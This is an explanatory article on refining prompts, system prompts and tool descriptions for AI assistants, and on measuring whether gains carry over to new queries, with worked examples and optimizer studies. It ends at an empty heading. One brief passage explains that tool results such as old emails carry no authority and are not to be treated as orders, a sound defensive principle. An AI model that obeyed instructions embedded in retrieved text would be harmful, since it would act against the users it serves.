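# Refining Prompts to Make AI Assistants More Reliable, and Testing Whether the Gains Hold on New Queries

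## What can be reworded, and what it means for a gain to carry over

A language model takes in text and produces text. An assistant is a product built around such a model. People can send it requests, it can usually call some outside functions, and it is given instructions on how to behave. When the assistant gets things wrong, the team that runs it can swap the model, rebuild the software around it, or change the text the model receives. In prompt refinement, the team edits all or part of the prompt to try to improve the answers, without changing the model.

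Teams test a new prompt wording on the queries they have, but users send different ones. An improvement on the team's queries may persist, shrink, or disappear on users' queries. Distinguishing these outcomes requires carefully defined terms.

### What the model receives

*A Single Rewrite Suffices* (Zhou, Alqudah and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that Microsoft runs inside company group chats. It has nine skills, including people search, calendar scheduling, email and a lookup of who reports to whom. A language model acting as a planner compares each query with a short description of every skill and picks one or more to run. If an employee asks such an assistant, "Who is Dana's manager, and is he free on Thursday?", that question is only a small part of what the model receives. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) makes the same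 point about Claude models.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that an operator places before the user's question in every conversation. The operator writes it and can change it at will. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude apps send such a text at the start of every conversation, and the company revises it periodically. It can revise the prompt without releasing a new model. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, points to two versions for Claude Haiku 4.5, dated three months apart.

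Teams that build on another company's model do not control all of the standing text. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, application builders write "developer" messages, and only OpenAI writes "system" messages. System messages take precedence, and builders may not know they exist.

The model also receives tool descriptions, which explain what each external function does, when to call it and with what arguments. In the Microsoft agent, the descriptions of skills serve this purpose. Descriptions of different tools can be very similar. Microsoft's *Work IQ Calendar reference (preview)*, which documents tools for customers' own agents, describes listCalendarView as a tool to "retrieve calendar occurrences within a specified time range for a user" and listEvents as a tool to "retrieve a list of events from a specified user's calendar".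 Because listEvents also accepts a start and an end time, either tool could answer the question about Thursday.

A team writes the descriptions for tools it builds, but when it uses a vendor's tools it takes the vendor's text, which the vendor can change. Microsoft's *Work IQ Mail reference (preview)* includes a warning that tool names and parameters might change, and in June Microsoft (2026) presented a version that combines hundreds of operations into ten generic tools. Wording that a customer had tuned for the old list of tools would then be used with a different one.

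When the model calls a tool, the result comes back as more text, such as calendar entries, an email thread, or a page from the staff handbook. The team doesn't write these passages, and they differ with every query, but the team can choose how many to fetch and how to lay them out. In OpenAI's scheme they have no authority by default, so the model should not treat a sentence in an old email as an order just because it reads like one.

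The conversation history holds what the user and the assistant have already written, and it grows with each turn. The team's influence here is also indirect. OpenAI cuts very long ChatGPT histories down to the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not notice. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, has the model summarize a long history and continues from the summary, according to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*. A team can also refine the instruction that asks for the summary.

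The user's request is new nearly every time, and the team sees it only after it is sent, if at all, but software can rewrite it before it reaches the model.

The most important distinction in refinement is whether a text serves one query or all of them. An employee who rephrases her own question wants one good answer and can often see whether she got it. A sentence in the standing instructions affects every later query, most of which its author will never read. Anthropic concludes that such shared text cannot be as specific as a single user's prompt.

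### Rewording, narrowing and adding information

People call almost any edit to these texts a rewrite, even though different edits do different things. For example, a tool for looking up managers might have the description "Finds a user's manager".

- **Rewording** keeps the content and changes the words: "Looks up the manager of a given user."
- **Narrowing** reduces the scope, adds constraints or fixes a format: "Use only for questions about reporting lines, and return one name."
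- **Adding information** supplies something the model had no way of knowing: "Contractors have no manager on record; their sponsor appears instead."

Two checks are enough to classify most edits. An edit narrows the task if it rules out an answer that the old text allowed. It adds information if the new text contains a fact that the model could not have got from the old text or from its training. Many real edits do both, and an edit that does neither is a rewording.

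An example from Zhou and colleagues shows that rewriting and narrowing can overlap. Two skills, PeopleSearch and GetUserManager, have nearly identical descriptions, and the planner sends a question meant for GetUserManager to PeopleSearch. A language model then receives the misrouted query and rewrites the description of GetUserManager, after which the planner chooses correctly. The paper calls this a rewrite, but the new description also defines the skill's scope by distinguishing it from PeopleSearch, so in the terms used here the change is at least partly narrowing.

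The same confusion has affected research on how sensitive models are to wording. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) suspected that much of the reported sensitivity came from test prompts that never stated the task. They compared ten bare prompts with ten that named the task and the permitted labels. On a multiple-choice exam, the accuracy of LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, had a standard deviation of 14.4 points across the bare prompts and 0.6 across the fuller ones. In that case, most of the apparent sensitivity to wording came from missing content. On a news-classification task with the same scoring method, however, the fuller prompts scored lower and varied more.

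*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) distinguishes prompt sensitivity, a change in behaviour between equivalent wordings, from specification fragility, which is failure under a task description that is incomplete, implicit or ambiguous. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, call a prompt "underspecified" when it leaves out essential requirements, so that several incompatible behaviours would all comply with it. In their example, a travel assistant's prompt never mentions visas, so some answers will include a visa reminder and others will not, and neither kind breaks an instruction. A developer who adds the requirement narrows the range of behaviour the prompt allows, even if the change is recorded as a rewording.

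How far a gain can be expected to carry over also depends on the kind of edit. Adding a true fact helps wherever the fact is relevant, while a constraint helps on the queries it fits and can hurt on others. For example, Anthropic used to instruct Claude Code to write almost no comments in code. That rule suited older models on the whole but was wrong for some requests, and Anthropic has since replaced it with an instruction to match the surrounding code. The effect of a pure rewording is the hardest to predict, because nothing about the task explains why one phrasing should work better than an equivalent one, and the reason, if there is one, probably lies in the particular model.

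### Accuracy, consistency and robustness to paraphrase

Accuracy is the share of queries that the assistant answers correctly. Among other things, it leaves out how much the assistant's results vary when it gets the same query again. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore measure consistency separately. They run each task several times, take the success rate *p* for that task, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average the results over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the assistant always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the assistant succeeds half the time. Two assistants with 50% accuracy can thus have consistency scores at opposite ends of the scale, if one gets the same half of the queries right every time and the other gets every query right on about half its attempts.

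An assistant is robust to paraphrase if it treats a request the same way when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. For example, "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" should lead to the same action. Rabanser and colleagues measure this by dividing accuracy on paraphrased requests by accuracy on the originals and capping the result at 1, so an assistant with 80% on the originals and 72% on the paraphrases scores 0.9. Because the ratio compares only totals, it would still be 1 if paraphrasing caused the assistant to fail ten queries it had gotten right and succeed on ten others it had gotten wrong.

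A new wording can raise one of these measures while leaving the others unchanged or lowering them, so calling a prompt "more reliable" is incomplete without specifying which measure improved.

### Measured gain and true gain

Call the queries that a team uses to revise a wording, or to choose between wordings, the tuning queries. Two differences then matter:

*measured gain* = new wording's score on the tuning queries − old wording's score on the tuning queries

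*true gain* = new wording's average score on the queries users will send − old wording's average score on those same queries

Nobody can observe the true gain, because it concerns queries that do not exist yet. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) describes this problem in statistical terms. It compares a prompt's empirical risk, which is its average error on a sample, with its population risk, which is its expected error over the distribution the sample came from.

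Their experiment with a hate-speech classifier shows how much the two gains can differ. A handwritten question, "Does this input contain hate speech?", produced errors on 17.5% of the tuning comments. The researchers then ran a prompt optimizer, software that proposes wordings, scores them on examples and keeps the best. Tuned for accuracy, it returned a much longer question with an error rate of 8.7%, a measured gain of 8.8 points. On separate test comments, the error rate was 14.5% for the handwritten question and 14.1% for the longer one, so the estimated true gain was 0.4 points, with overlapping confidence intervals. This is one small case, and *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports a smaller average gap. Across 17 edited prompts, accuracy rose by 7.9 points on the queries that guided the search and by 5.2 points on test queries.

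A related quantity, the generalization gap, is one wording's score on the tuning queries minus its score on new queries. Rearranging the definitions gives a useful identity:

*measured gain* − *true gain* = new wording's gap − old wording's gap

In the hate-speech case, the long question was 91.3% accurate on the tuning comments and 85.9% accurate on the test comments, a gap of 5.4 points. The handwritten question was 82.5% and 85.5% accurate, a gap of −3.0 points. The difference between these gaps is the 8.4 points of gain that did not carry over. The new wording's gap alone explains only about two thirds of that shortfall, which is a good reason to run the old wording on the new queries as well.

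The true gain is an average weighted by how often each kind of query turns up. A wording could therefore help with a hundred routine calendar questions, make the assistant mishandle an unusual request to delete a batch of messages, and still have a positive true gain. OpenAI's *Building resilient prompts using an evaluation flywheel* (2025) sets a stricter standard, under which a resilient prompt gives good answers over the whole range of possible inputs, including rare ones.

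### Development, validation and held-out sets

To estimate the true gain, a team has to set aside some queries that it doesn't use to refine the prompt. Suppose the workplace assistant's team has 200 past queries with known correct answers. It randomly splits them into a development set of 60, a validation set of 60 and a held-out set of 80, the same proportions as in *BT-APE* (2026), a study of prompts for classifying software requirements. The scores below are invented.

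| Set | What the team does with it | Old wording | New wording | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development (60) | Reads the failures and drafts four new descriptions | 39 right (65%) | 54 right (90%) | 25 points |
| Validation (60) | Scores the four drafts and keeps the best | 42 right (70%) | 51 right (85%) | 15 points |
| Held-out (80) | Scores the old wording and the chosen draft once, at the end | 56 right (70%) | 62 right (77.5%) | 7.5 points |

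The team had seen the development failures when it wrote the drafts, so success on those queries proves little. The validation queries did not shape the drafts, but the team used them to choose among four, and the highest of four scores tends to be partly luck. Only the 7.5 points can serve as an estimate of the true gain, and the estimate is rough because it rests on a net difference of six queries.

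A held-out set can also be used only once. If the team reads the failures from it and then edits the prompt again, those 80 queries become development queries, and the next estimate needs new ones.

Assigning queries at random does not always keep the sets distinct. If twenty of the 200 queries concern the same office move, some will probably land in each set, and the held-out queries will resemble the ones the team studied. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) guards against this by splitting its tasks by topic, so that no topic from the tuning tasks recurs in the held-out tasks.

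Published work uses the names of these sets loosely, so it is safer to check how a team used the queries. Many papers call the development set the training set. In OpenAI's guide, "validation" queries are the ones a team studies while editing the prompt of a judge (the program, model or person that scores an answer), so they are development queries in the sense used here. In their tests on a public collection of about 16,000 tools, Zhou and colleagues use the same name for queries they held out.

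### Three meanings of "new"

A held-out set from the same log tests a wording on new queries of the same kind, such as next week's questions about managers and meetings, from the same staff and in roughly the same mix.

Shifted queries differ from the tuning queries in kind, difficulty or source. For example, the company might open an office in Lyon and start getting questions in French, or staff might begin to put three requests in one message. *TextReg* (2026) points out that a tuned prompt may keep performing well on held-out samples from the original source while getting worse on harder variants or related tasks. The paper defines the generalization gap relative to a chosen target distribution, so the same prompt has a different gap for each kind of shift. A claim that a prompt generalizes to shifted queries should therefore specify the shift.

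"New" can also mean the same queries put to another model. A team may switch models on purpose, or a vendor may update the model without the team's knowledge. Yang and colleagues imitate both situations by running the same prompts on three dated versions of GPT-4o and on three successive releases in the Llama 3 family. To test whether a refined wording's gain carries over, the old wording must be run on the new model too. If both wordings score 90% there, the gain has disappeared.

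## Checking whether wording is the cause of the errors

Rewording a prompt can fix only the errors that the old wording caused, and many errors have other causes. The share of errors that better wording could remove is called headroom. A team can estimate it by reading failed answers before editing the prompt.

Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, define headroom as the best score that any text could reach with the same model, settings and scoring, minus the current score, measured in points. No finite experiment can establish that best score. Finding a better prompt shows that the headroom was at least as large as the gain, but failing to find one shows much less.

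### Why an answer fails

A judge sometimes marks a correct answer wrong, so it's worth rereading each failed answer to check for this before looking for a cause in the assistant.

The model may be missing knowledge. If an employee asks who approves travel for the Lyon office, and the answer is in neither the model's training nor the text it receives, rephrasing the prompt won't produce it. The team can check by pasting the fact in front of the query and running it again. The team can then add a short fact that rarely changes to the prompt, but this adds information rather than rewording the prompt. If the model lacks a skill or a whole body of knowledge, the team needs document search or a stronger model.

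A limit on output length may also cause errors. In *Compile as Hypothesis*, Yang and Li (2026) capped a model's output at 150 tokens (words or pieces of words). Its score fell to 0.15 out of 1, and none of their six methods of preparing a prompt raised it. Rerunning the query with a higher cap shows whether the cap is the cause. Calls that time out look similar in a table of scores. In one of Giummarra and colleagues' conditions, 9 of 250 calls timed out and scored zero, compared with one in each of the other conditions.

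In a format or protocol error, the model produces the right content in the wrong form, or passes arguments to a tool in the wrong layout. A person reading the output can usually find the answer in it. Yang and Li divide headroom into knowledge, physical (room to answer) and protocol types, and conclude that prompt optimization can help only with protocol errors.

Their scheme leaves out two causes that come from the people who write the prompt. One is an unstated requirement, such as a company's expectation that meeting times will be in the user's time zone. It shows up when a reviewer rejects an answer for breaking a rule that isn't in the prompt.

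The other problem is a request that can be read in several ways. *When Stability Fails* (2026) gave language models the same data and two nearly identical prompts, each asking for a ranked list of 20 genes. One prompt stressed statistical significance and the other stressed the size of the effect. For some models the two lists had few genes in common, even though each prompt produced very stable lists when run repeatedly. Rerunning a query therefore won't reveal that it is ambiguous. A better check is to have two colleagues separately write down what a correct answer would be. If nearly everyone who makes the request means the same thing, the standing instructions can state that meaning; otherwise, the assistant has to ask which meaning is intended.

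### Four optimizers that found nothing to gain

Yang and Li tested how often prompt optimizers improve a strong reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. They treated each optimized prompt as unproven until it beat the original. Their main model was qwen3.8-flash, and their own tasks were financial analysis, contract extraction and mathematics.

They compared four families of optimizer:

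- Genome search divides a prompt into components, such as the role, the constraints, the examples and the output format, and tries random substitutions.
- Profile-guided mutation makes the same kinds of substitution but favours some components, based on a profile of the model's strengths and weaknesses.
- GEPA has a language model read failed answers and rewrite the prompt freely.
- ESPO diagnoses failures, proposes rewrites grouped by strategy, and chooses among them by resampling their scores.

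The researchers ran each new prompt and the original on the same day, because scores drift. When they repeated the original prompt, its score moved by up to 0.007 within a day and by 0.028 between days. A team that scored its old wording on Monday and its new one on Thursday could record a gain of 0.028 even if the new wording made no difference.

None of the four families produced a significant gain on this model. On the financial task, the original prompt scored 0.6666, a handwritten prompt 0.6685, and a genome search starting from the original 0.6664. GEPA's prompt scored 0.0024 higher than the original prompt run on the same day. The same genome search left the scores unchanged at 0.9771 on contracts and 0.8436 on mathematics.

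Scores fell sharply in some searches that first changed the prompt according to rules derived from the model's profile and only then looked for improvements. On the financial task, 3 of 5 random seeds (starting points for the search's random choices) collapsed to about 0.13, close to the lowest score the judge gives. The other two reached only about 0.57, well below the original prompt's score. One of three contract runs also collapsed. All 12 runs that started from the original prompt stayed stable, so the collapses are evidence against those starting rules more than against prompt search in general.

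Yang and Li also used public benchmarks. The model solved all 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, which left nothing to improve. On 190 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond, five ways of preparing the prompt scored between 0.853 and 0.868, and GEPA went through 28 rounds without accepting a rewrite. They also used a 90-problem subset of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, because the model got only about 10% right. All six conditions got 2 or 3 of 30 questions right. GEPA had added domain rules to its prompt, including conventions for SMILES, a notation for molecules, but they did not help.

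These ties are weaker evidence than they look, because most of the experiments were small. The default split was 5 development, 8 validation and 20 held-out examples. A type of failure that affects one query in ten will be absent from five random examples 59% of the time, so the optimizer may have no example of it to work from. With eight validation examples, a single answer moves accuracy by 12.5 points. If held-out answers are scored only as right or wrong, the new wording must fix at least six of the 20, a gain of 30 points, to reach 5% significance in a paired test, even if it breaks none. Yang and Li's partial-credit scores can register smaller changes, but their 0.007 noise band comes from reruns on the same examples and doesn't measure how much the result would change with a different 20.

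The result on the 190 GPQA questions is stronger evidence than the tie on Humanity's Last Exam, where three correct answers out of 30 are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 2% to 27%. That tie could hide a useful gain, although a second round with 100 problems also found no significant difference. The null result doesn't extend to every model, since GEPA raised gpt-6's score on the financial task by about 14 points, partly by reconstructing the judge's scoring rules.

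### Where search did find gains

Giummarra and colleagues ran GEPA on two models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, with larger held-out sets and got mixed results. On 250 competition problems from MATH-500, GEPA's prompts raised accuracy by 5.6 points for DeepSeek and 7.6 for Qwen. On 500 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several passages, GEPA produced no gain, and for Qwen it returned the original one-line prompt. A handwritten prompt made both models slightly worse.

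DeepSeek's winning MATH prompt suggests why the tasks differed. It told the model to output only the final answer, to give exact values instead of decimals, and to write multiple-choice answers in a particular way. Much of that gain came from reformatting answers that were already correct but that the scoring program had rejected because of their form.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, found a similar pattern. They ran six optimizers on four tasks, three times each, with Claude Haiku 4.5. Of the 72 resulting prompts, 49% scored below the plain starting prompt. But on one task, HelpSteer2, all six methods beat the starting prompt on average, and the best raised the score from 68.0 to 74.8. That task called for a structured evaluation in JSON, a data format that Haiku could produce but did not use by default. On the other three tasks, no method gained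 more than 1.1 points. With another model, Amazon Nova Lite, only one of the six methods improved the HelpSteer2 score. Headroom therefore depends on the model as well as the task.

Zhang and colleagues propose a quick test: write 10 to 20 candidate prompts, score them on 20 held-out questions, and optimize only if the best one beats the original by more than 2 points. This separated their one success from their three failures, but four tasks are few, and a 2-point threshold is very low for 20 questions. If answers are scored as right or wrong, each question is worth 5 points, and the best of 15 candidates that are no better than the original will often get one more question right by luck. The test is therefore better at showing that a task has no obvious room for improvement than that it has some.

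Gains from prompt search are fairly common. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), GEPA improved average accuracy on chess puzzles for six of eight models.

### Sensitivity to format, then and now

The belief that small changes in wording matter a great deal comes largely from tests on earlier models. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the layout of prompts: separators, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of options. In the most extreme case, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B on one task differed by 76 points between equivalent layouts. Across the models and settings they compared, the median difference between the best and worst of ten layouts was 7.5 points. For GPT-3.5, which they tested with far more layouts, the median difference was 6.4 points.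 Layouts that suited one model often did not suit another.

Later work attributes part of such effects to how answers are scored. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. A common automatic method scores a multiple-choice answer by the probability the model assigns to each option, regardless of what it would have written. Gemma-2's accuracy on a science exam ranged from 25% to 90% across templates by that method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation was half a point. People who checked a sample of answers found that 73% of questions had the same outcome, right or wrong, under all 12 templates, while the outcome for the other 27% varied with the template.

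In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) ran a more demanding test on eight reasoning models, using the admission exam for American law schools. Each model answered the same questions under three prompts. The minimal prompt was just a request for the answer. The structured prompt gave the model the role of an expert instructor and a method of elimination to follow. The constrained prompt allowed only a single letter as the response.

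Ku compared the results with Cochran's Q, a test for three or more conditions applied to the same questions. It uses the questions that a model got right under some prompts and wrong under others, and checks whether those differences favour one prompt more than chance would. A high p-value doesn't prove that the prompts are equally good, since the test may have too little data to detect a difference. Ku therefore added equivalence tests, in which two prompts pass only if the data rule out a difference of 2 points or more. The table gives the accuracy on 1,037 questions from ten past exams.

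| Model | Minimal | Structured | Constrained | *p* (Cochran's Q) | Equivalence tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% | .627 | 9 of 9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 97.8% | .895 | 9 of 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 97.8% | 98.2% | .169 | 8 of 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.9% | .834 | 8 of 9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 96.5% | 97.0% | .528 | 5 of 9 |
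| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.3% | 93.2% | .967 | 4 of 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.9% | 56.6% | .674 | 0 of 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 61.7% | 62.7% | .617 | 0 of 9 |

No model shows a significant difference, but only GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed every equivalence test. For the two small models, differences of more than 2 points remain possible.

A small test can mislead a team about the effect of wording. In Ku's smaller test, a 77-question exam, the Llama 8B model scored 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1% under the three prompts, and the 17-point difference between the minimal and constrained prompts was significant. The effect disappeared on the larger set of 1,037 questions.

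The strongest models are a poor test of how much wording can help. GPT-5 missed about 12 of the 1,037 questions with the minimal prompt, so better wording could not have raised its accuracy by much more than a percentage point. The small models are a better test because they got around 40% wrong, and neither an expert persona nor a prescribed method clearly helped them. The 7B model did improve when a separate scorer, trained on official explanations, picked the best of five answers. This raised accuracy on the 77 questions from 51.9% to 63.6%.

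An LSAT question also states the task, supplies all the facts and lists the possible answers, so there are few requirements for a prompt to leave out. Other tasks leave more unspecified. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) reports that even strong models remain sensitive to the form of the answer, such as multiple choice or free text.

### When the prompt contains rules that nobody had written down

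*ArguAgent* (Kleiman, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the prompt mattered a lot. The system grades school students' scientific arguments from 0 to 4 so that teachers can form discussion groups. A bare claim earns 1, a claim with evidence earns 2, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim earns 3. To earn a 4, the student must also address another position.

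With only these definitions in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini graded 0.85 levels too high on average. It often gave students credit for reasoning when they had only expanded on a claim. The human graders had faced similar doubts. After scoring 21 answers separately, four of them discussed their disagreements and agreed on five principles, including that elaboration isn't reasoning and that graders should count only what the student states. The researchers added these principles to the prompt, along with criteria for evidence and a decision tree. The model then graded 0.11 levels too low on average.

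Kleiman and colleagues measured agreement with the human grades by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The new prompt raised kappa from 0.531 to 0.686. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5.2 then raised it to 0.708. They attribute 89% of the improvement to the prompt and 11% to the model.

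The 89% depends heavily on the choice of measure. The share of grades that matched the human grade exactly rose from 42.4% to 50.3% with the new prompt, and then to 68.7% with the new model. By that measure, the prompt accounts for only 30% of the improvement. The researchers also never ran GPT-5.2 with the old prompt, so the newer model might have avoided some of the errors without the extra rules. The researchers revised the prompt based on disagreements in the first run, and the paper describes no separate set of answers for that step, so part of the gain may be specific to the answers used for the revisions. Researchers also wrote all 200 student answers, on a single topic. Even so, the correction of such a large bias is good evidence that the original prompt lacked something the model needed.

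ArguAgent fits the explanation that prompts help when they supply information the model lacks. Yang and colleagues tested this almost directly. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks and wrote prompts that each stated ten of them, so that every requirement appeared in some prompts but not others. When a prompt left a requirement out, the models' success at meeting it fell by 22.6% on average and by 93.1% in the worst case.

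The same experiment shows why many additions to a prompt have no effect. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for requirements about format, but 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning travellers about the weather when it matters. Developers often write instructions the models don't need, since the models already met 65.2% of the requirements taken from existing prompts when nobody stated them.

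Other results fit the simple explanation less well. GEPA's rules about molecular notation gave the model information, but they did not help on Humanity's Last Exam. Giummarra and colleagues also tested SkillOpt, an optimizer that edits a document of advice for the model. On HotpotQA, it added a rule telling DeepSeek to include qualifying phrases in its answers. The scoring favoured short answers, and the score dropped by 6.2 points. Qwen's gain on MATH-500 was largest in intermediate algebra, where accuracy on 52 problems rose from 63.5% to 92.3%. It's unclear whether the longer prompt taught the model how to write its answers or helped it do the algebra.

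The most dependable gains come from telling a model what counts as a correct answer, provided the description is accurate, the model would not have inferred it anyway, and the model can follow it.

### A worked triage of 40 failures

Suppose the team behind the workplace assistant scores 160 logged queries, and its judge marks 40 answers wrong (these counts are invented). The team reads all 40 and applies the checks described above.

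| Cause | Failures | A change of text could fix |
|---|---|---|
| The judge marked a correct answer wrong | 4 | none (not errors) |
| Too little room, or the call timed out | 5 | 0 |
| Missing knowledge | 11 | 4 (short, lasting facts) |
| Misread format or protocol | 8 | 8 |
| Unstated requirement | 7 | 7 |
| Several readings | 5 | 3 (nearly everyone means the same thing) |
| **Total** | **40** | **22** |

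Once the team corrects the judge's mistakes, the assistant has 124 right answers out of 160 (77.5%) and 36 real errors. Changes to the prompt's text could fix an estimated 22 of those errors at most (61%), which would raise accuracy by 13.75 points. Most of the 22 need new content. Rephrasing what the prompt already contains could fix at most the eight format errors, a gain of 5 points.

These figures rest on the team's judgment, which the team can test by writing the missing rule or fact directly into the prompt for each of the 22 failures and running each query three times. If 16 come out right every time, the working limit on the gain becomes 10 points, for an accuracy of 87.5%. A cleverer prompt might still beat that, but a single prompt shared by all queries will more likely fall short, because it may break some of the 124 answers that are now right. Because the sample has only 160 queries,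 the true share of queries with fixable failures could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 16%.

If the company wants 95% accuracy, the assistant needs 152 correct answers on these queries, and the team can expect no more than 140 even after rewording the prompt. The other 12 would have to come from better document search, a higher output limit or a stronger model.

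## Rewording or narrowing the user's request

A team can add its missing rules to the standing instructions, but other gaps are in the user's request, and often only the user can fill them.

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied what people leave out of their questions. For two weeks they logged three junior researchers' conversations with a deep research agent, a system that runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. They found 203 questions that a researcher had reformulated after seeing an answer, and in 176 of them the final version contained information missing from the first. Of those 176 first versions, 45% lacked scope (such as a period, place or population), 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer.

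The team then removed the same kinds of detail from benchmark questions and gave both versions to three agents. When scope or technical terms were missing, the answers scored significantly worse against the full question in most comparisons. Missing preferences did less harm. The citations supported the agents' claims about as well as before, so checking the sources would not have revealed that a report answered a different question.

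Paraphrasing a request can change the answer even when it adds no information. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), paraphrasing exam questions lowered the accuracy of two small models by 6 to 10 points. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about pathology slides. Paraphrasing left their average accuracy about the same but changed 8% to 23% of the answers. Software that only polishes a request will probably change some answers too, but there is no particular reason to expect the answers to improve overall.

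### One vague request, handled three ways

Suppose an employee tells the workplace assistant, "Move my meeting with Dana to later." Her calendar shows a one-to-one with Dana on Tuesday and a budget review with Dana and six other people on Thursday. She wants the budget review moved to the following week.

A rewording such as "Please reschedule my meeting with Dana to a later time" reads better, but the assistant still has to guess which meeting and which day.

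The rewriter might narrow the request to "Move my one-to-one with Dana on Tuesday to a later time the same day." The assistant can act on this at once, but the rewriter has made two reasonable assumptions that are wrong. The new text doesn't distinguish them from what the employee wrote, so the assistant moves Tuesday's meeting and correctly reports that it followed the instruction.

The assistant might ask, "Do you mean Tuesday's one-to-one or Thursday's budget review?" The user's reply would correct a wrong assumption about which meeting she meant, but the assistant would still misunderstand her if it took "later" to mean later that day.

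A team can teach users to write fuller requests, suggest a rewrite for the user to approve, rewrite the request without telling the user, or have the assistant ask clarifying questions. These options differ mainly in who does the work and whether the user sees an assumption before the assistant acts on it.

### Teaching users to write fuller requests

In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?* (2024), Ma, Shen and colleagues randomly assigned 30 novices to two kinds of training. One group practised stating requirements and got automated feedback on any that were missing or unclear. The other had conventional training in prompt writing. The first group improved by 20% and the second by 1%, and running the prompts through an optimizer did not close the gap. The participants were writing reusable prompts for small applications, such as a travel adviser, so the result may not apply to someone typing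 a quick question.

Other training studies give weaker evidence. In *The Effect of Education in Prompt Engineering*, Bashardoust, Feng and colleagues had 29 science journalists write social media posts with ChatGPT-3.5 before and after a two-hour workshop. Afterwards the journalists rated their own expertise higher and the model's helpfulness lower, and readers' ratings of the posts were mixed. The study had no untrained group, so some of the change could have come from practice. *Understanding Learner-LLM Chatbot Interactions and the Impact of Prompting Guidelines* (2025) reports better prompts and conversations after training, with no significant difference between three sets of guidelines.

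Training takes time from every user, and each new employee needs it too. It also can't help much when users don't know what their prompt is missing. For example, a researcher who doesn't know the technical term for her topic won't learn it from a course on writing prompts.

### Suggesting a rewrite for approval

The assistant can show a rewritten request and let the user accept, edit or reject it. In the example, the employee would see "Tuesday" on the screen before the assistant moved anything, and could correct it. Each correction would also show the team a wrong assumption its rewriter makes.

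Each suggestion adds a step to the request. This matters little before a research task that takes half an hour, but it is annoying before a simple lookup. The method also depends on users reading the suggestion, and they can easily approve a fluent rewrite without noticing that one detail is wrong.

### Rewriting the request silently

Silent rewriting saves the user a step, but it requires another model call, which costs the operator money and adds a short delay. The idea goes back at least to Rephrase and Respond, a 2023 technique in which a model restates a question in its own words before answering it.

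Newer systems often use a separate rewriter. According to OpenAI's *Deep research*, an intermediate model in ChatGPT asks clarifying questions, then combines the request and the replies into a more detailed prompt for the research model. Developers who use the research models directly get neither step unless they build it. In *TAPR*, Savolainen, Bastianelli and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to rewrite prompts, with rewards based on a judge's ratings of both the new prompt and the resulting answer. Its rewrites raised accuracy on a set of factual questions and a set of arithmetic problems. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a mediator model that draws on past interactions to turn vague messages into explicit instructions. This reduced the drop in model performance that occurs when users reveal what they want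 over several turns.

Rewriting can also spoil requests that were already good. *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026) found that, in document search, rewriting lowered ranking quality by 9.0% on a collection whose queries already suited the documents well, because the rewriter replaced useful terms. On a collection with poorer queries, rewriting raised quality by 5.1% by standardizing the terminology. A simple filter for selecting which queries to rewrite avoided the worst losses but didn't reliably beat leaving every query alone. Even perfect selection would have gained only about 3 points.

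The strongest evidence on how silent rewriting affects people at work comes from a randomized experiment with images, reported in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024). In December 2023, the researchers asked people to reproduce a target picture in at least ten attempts. Each of the 1,893 participants in the analysis used DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 silently rewriting each prompt.

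The researchers scored each image by its similarity to the target. DALL-E 3 beat DALL-E 2 by an average of 0.0164 without rewriting, but by only 0.0069 when GPT-4 rewrote the prompts, a 58% smaller gain. GPT-4 often added unnecessary details or slightly changed what the participant meant. Copying a picture is an especially hard test for a rewriter because any invented detail makes the copy worse, and GPT-4 is now an old model. Someone who just wanted an attractive picture might have liked the additions. Still, the experiment shows that a rewriter meant to improve results can hinder users who know exactly what they want.

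### Rewriting requests whose answers had disappointed

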